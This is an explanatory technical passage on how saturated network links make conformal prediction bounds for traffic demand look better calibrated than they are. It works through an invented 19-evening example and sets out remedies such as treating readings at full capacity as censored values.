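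Coverage looks better than it is when demand exceeds a link's capacity, because the meter records only the traffic the link carries. In an invented example, a link has a capacity of 10 Gbit/s, and demand on 19 comparable evenings was 8.1, 8.3, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1, 9.2, 9.3, 9.4, 9.6, 9.7, 9.9, 10.4, 10.8, 11.3, 11.9 and 12.6 Gbit/s. The meter showed 10.0 on each of the last five evenings listed, so the operator has no record of the actual demand. For a 90% upper bound, the conformal rule takes the 18th smallest reading, which is 10.0 Gbit/s. That bound covers all 19 readings but only 14 of the 19 demand values.

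| | True demand | Recorded load |
|---|---|---|
| 18th smallest value (Gbit/s) | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| Evenings at or below 10.0 Gbit/s | 14 of 19 (74%) | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Demand exceeded 10.0 Gbit/s on 26% of evenings, and the link would need 11.9 Gbit/s to meet the 90% target. But no reading can exceed 10.0 Gbit/s, so the operator would publish that figure as the upper bound, never see a reading above it, and might conclude that the link needs no upgrade. Recording more evenings would not correct the error.

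Leaving out the evenings when the link was full would make things worse, since it removes exactly the highest demands. It is safer to treat each of those readings as "10.0 or more". A bound of 11 Gbit/s then has 14 certain hits and five unknown outcomes, so its coverage lies somewhere between 74% and 100%. (The true figure is 84%.)

The cautious choice for calibration is to treat the five unknown values as infinite. The 18th smallest value is then infinite, so the record gives no finite 90% bound. The highest level with a finite bound is 14/20, or 70%. Because the substitute values are never lower than the true ones, the conformal guarantee still holds if demand is exchangeable from evening to evening. If readings are averaged over five minutes, the operator should also treat values slightly below capacity as suspect, because the link may have been full for part of that time.

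The problem is worse when the forecast sets the capacity. If an operator allocates a slice capacity equal to the upper bound of its prediction interval, recorded traffic can never exceed that bound, so measured coverage of the upper bound is always 100%. A model retrained on this record may then underestimate demand, which lowers the limit further.

The operator therefore needs evidence from outside the full link. Counts of dropped packets show when demand exceeded capacity, but not by how much, since applications resend lost data and slow down. Queue lengths give more information, and *Queues with Censored Demand and Autoregressive Net Input* (2011) uses them to estimate the hidden demand in simulations. The scheduler of Cohen and colleagues relies on devices to report when they could not send an urgent packet, because it could not otherwise detect that a frame had failed.

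An upgrade can also reveal the hidden demand. If the operator in the example raised the link's capacity to 15 Gbit/s, traffic would exceed the old bound of 10.0 Gbit/s on about a quarter of evenings, even though demand had not grown. This would set off a coverage alarm, and the operator would have to recalibrate using readings from after the upgrade.
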